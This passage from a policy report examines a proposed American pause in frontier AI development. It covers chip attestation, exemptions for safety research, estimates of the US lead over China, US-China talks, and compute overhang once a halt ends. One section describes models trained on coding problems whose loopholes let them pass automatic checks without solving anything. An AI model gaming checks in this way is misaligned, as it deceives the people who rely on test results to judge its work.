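For a domestic pause, these controls may be more than a government needs. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and ordinary law enforcement should be enough for American companies. It suggests adding software proofs, such as a signed statement from a protected part of a chip showing which program the chip ran. A company would have trouble faking one without physically tampering with its own data center. A national government might well tamper with its own, so the group wants better hardware before any treaty with China. If a treaty came before the hardware was ready, each country might have to shut down most of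 its AI chips temporarily. The group also worries about "dark compute", unmonitored chips outside the agreement.

Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. This is a good reason not to make a first American pause depend on new chips. There are only a few frontier developers, and a regulator can put inspectors inside each of them. But the inspectors have to interpret what they find, which is hardest when a company says it is doing safety research.

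### Safety research that also improves the model

Suppose a team trains a halted model on thousands of coding problems, some with loopholes that let the model pass the automatic checks without solving anything. The team penalizes the model for using the loopholes and calls this safety research, because it teaches the model not to cheat. The penalty also leads the model to solve more coding problems. A capabilities team could run nearly the same experiment with the same code and number of chips.

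An inspector could more easily check where the work goes than use motives or results to decide whether it is safety or capabilities research. A researcher may sincerely want both, and making a model more reliable nearly always makes it more useful. During a halt, a rule could let a team run an experiment but forbid anyone to put the resulting weights or training data into the next model until the halt ends. The researchers would still remember what they learned, so the rule would slow the transfer of ideas without stopping it.

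The AI Futures Project's remedy is to make companies publish their safety work. A regulator could at first reserve about 5% of a company's computing power for this work, a share small enough to tolerate even if the company used all of it to make models more capable. Researchers could ask auditors to keep particular details secret, but the auditors would ensure that any advance in capabilities was made public. If the arrangement worked, the regulator would raise the share to about 25%.

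Even then, the group expects safety research to improve capabilities somewhat. Its forecasts assume that devoting 25% of a company's computing power to safety research improves capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to capabilities research, so a fifth of the safety effort would in effect work against the slowdown. Nobody has measured that figure, but it gives drafters a sense of how much an exemption might weaken the slowdown. Alternatively, auditors could estimate how much a company would gain from using its safety findings in its best models, and the regulator could adjust the share allowed for safety research accordingly.

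A generous exemption for safety work is probably worth the risk in a two-week pause, because a company could do little other research under it in that time. In a year-long pause, a company would have more opportunity and more reason to label its ordinary research as safety work.

### How far behind the rivals are

The most common objection to any American halt is that China would use the time to catch up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should answer for what they create, but also stressed staying ahead.

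The AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months in August 2026. In November, Amodei estimated it at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Estimates of the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download, vary more. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, in data through May. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

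The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen. Comparisons of released models may also understate the lead, since American companies hold back stronger models for months. Either way, the lead is short compared with the three years the US government took to write its rules on gain-of-function research, and fairly long compared with a 60-day wait.

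Open-weight models pose a different problem from a Chinese laboratory because anyone can download them. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce halts a closed model because it can help design a pathogen. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears four months later, the halt has delayed public access to that ability by only four months. The delay could still help if laboratories and hospitals used it to prepare. But renewing the halt after that would restrict one company while the same ability was available to everyone.

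A rival inside the United States can have much the same effect. Leicht warned that if even one major developer refused to join a voluntary slowdown, the risk would be almost as high as before. A statute would solve that problem among American developers but not among foreign ones.

### What slower laboratories leave to copy

Supporters of a slowdown reply that Chinese developers' progress depends on American work. According to the AI Futures Project, much of this progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. If American work stopped, Chinese developers would soon have less to copy. The group estimates that China would then take about a year to catch up.

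That estimate implies that China is moving at about half the American pace. If the leader stopped, a rival six months behind would draw level in six months at the leader's current pace, and in a year at half that pace. On this assumption, a complete American halt of 60 days would shorten the lead by about one month, and a six-month halt would shorten it by about three. A waiting period would shorten it less, because American researchers could keep working with older models.

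The AI Futures Project favors slowing down, and its estimate is a judgment about a situation that hasn't happened. Chinese developers would also have good reason to do more original research if they could no longer copy. But a halt still seems likely to slow them as well, and if it does, the objection that rivals would gain from it is weaker.

The reply fits some halts better than others. Under Amodei's waiting period, the developer could still sell its new model, so a Chinese company that obtained access could start distilling it on the first day. Halting release would leave less to distill, but it wouldn't slow the developer's research. The waiting period would do the most to limit recursive self-improvement, but rather little to prevent copying, at least until it had delayed a few generations of models.

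Whether rivals gain from a pause also depends on theft. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a foreign government's spies, so if one raced to build a superhuman model, China might steal it almost immediately. A company that slowed its research and spent the time on security could end up further ahead. But a pause without that security work would give thieves more time to steal a powerful model from a poorly protected server.

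The American government is trying to protect its lead by restricting chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that NVIDIA's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to develop their own. He thought their chipmaking was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can pause for longer than the gap between models suggests without losing its lead, though he has reason to be optimistic because he is defending the policy.

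### Talks with China since September

China's Foreign Ministry described the September proposals to slow AI development as "fearmongering". Experts quoted in the Global Times thought that Americans on both sides of the pause debate really wanted to contain China. American supporters of a pause make that suspicion harder to dispel when they argue that it would preserve the US lead. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

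When Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). American officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still considered these steps important.

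The November dialogue was to cover testing methods and set up a direct way for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

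None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Shared testing methods could still matter a good deal for a later pause, because the two governments would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model before they could agree to stop making one. An incident line could also help if Chinese officials learned directly from American ones why a model had failed, but neither side could use it to find out whether the other was secretly training a successor.

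### What happens when the halt ends

According to the "overhang" argument, a halt may only store up progress for later, even if everyone obeys it. While training is paused, manufacturers keep making chips, researchers keep having ideas, and companies keep collecting data. When training resumes, developers use all of it at once, and capabilities jump.

The Labor Department found that steel mills caught up on lost production after a strike. That was good for steel, but a similar catch-up after a pause in AI development could be dangerous, because safety researchers and the public would have to deal in a few weeks with changes that would otherwise have arrived over several months.

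The argument assumes that companies will keep buying chips they can't use for training and that researchers can improve their methods without trying them on large new models. It also assumes that developers can quickly turn the stored chips and ideas into a better model, and that the law won't slow them down.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first two. Suppose that better chips and better methods each account for half of normal progress, and that a halt lasts six months. If a share c of the usual progress in chips continues during the halt, and a share m of the usual progress in methods, then:

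lasting delay = 6 × (1 − (c + m)/2) months

The rest of the six months is the jump, meaning the progress that developers recover once training resumes.

| Chip progress that continues | Progress in methods that continues | Jump on resumption | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 6 months' worth | None |
| All | Half | 4.5 months' worth | 1.5 months |
| Half | Half | 3 months' worth | 3 months |
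| None | None | None | 6 months |

In this calculation, a halt never leaves developers further ahead than they would have been without it. At worst, it delays nothing and compresses six months of progress into one jump. The real outcome could be worse if weaker companies caught up during the halt, because the race would be closer when everyone resumed. It could be better if researchers used the time to learn how to control existing models, since the jump would then start from a safer position.

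The overhang would probably be incomplete. A company that can't train new models has less reason to buy chips, although demand from customers might keep it buying. Many ideas that look promising in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who can't run large ones would waste more time. Training also takes weeks or months, so any jump after the pause would be spread out.

The modeling available for 2026 suggests that the overhang can still be very large if a halt covers only one stage. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which means the company would recover about 94% of the lost time. But nearly all other research continues during that delay, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effects of a halt on all capabilities work.

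A full pause has its own overhang problem. The AI Futures Project concedes that even if companies had to use all their chips to serve customers, people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The group worries more about long international pauses, in which unused computing power could build up and cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for such an agreement, but thinks this is less necessary for a domestic pause.

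A cap on capabilities research can create an overhang even if no chips sit idle. Larsen and Dean's cap would reduce the share of computing power their example company uses for this research from 64% to 15%. As soon as the cap ended, the company could more than quadruple the computing power it uses for capabilities research without buying more chips.

A law could prevent much of this by ending the halt gradually. It might raise such a cap by a few percentage points a month, or let developers resume one training run at a time, with tests in between. Slow permitting after the 2010 drilling moratorium infuriated the industry but kept the rigs from all restarting at once. A published schedule would also stagger restarts, and companies would know when they could resume.
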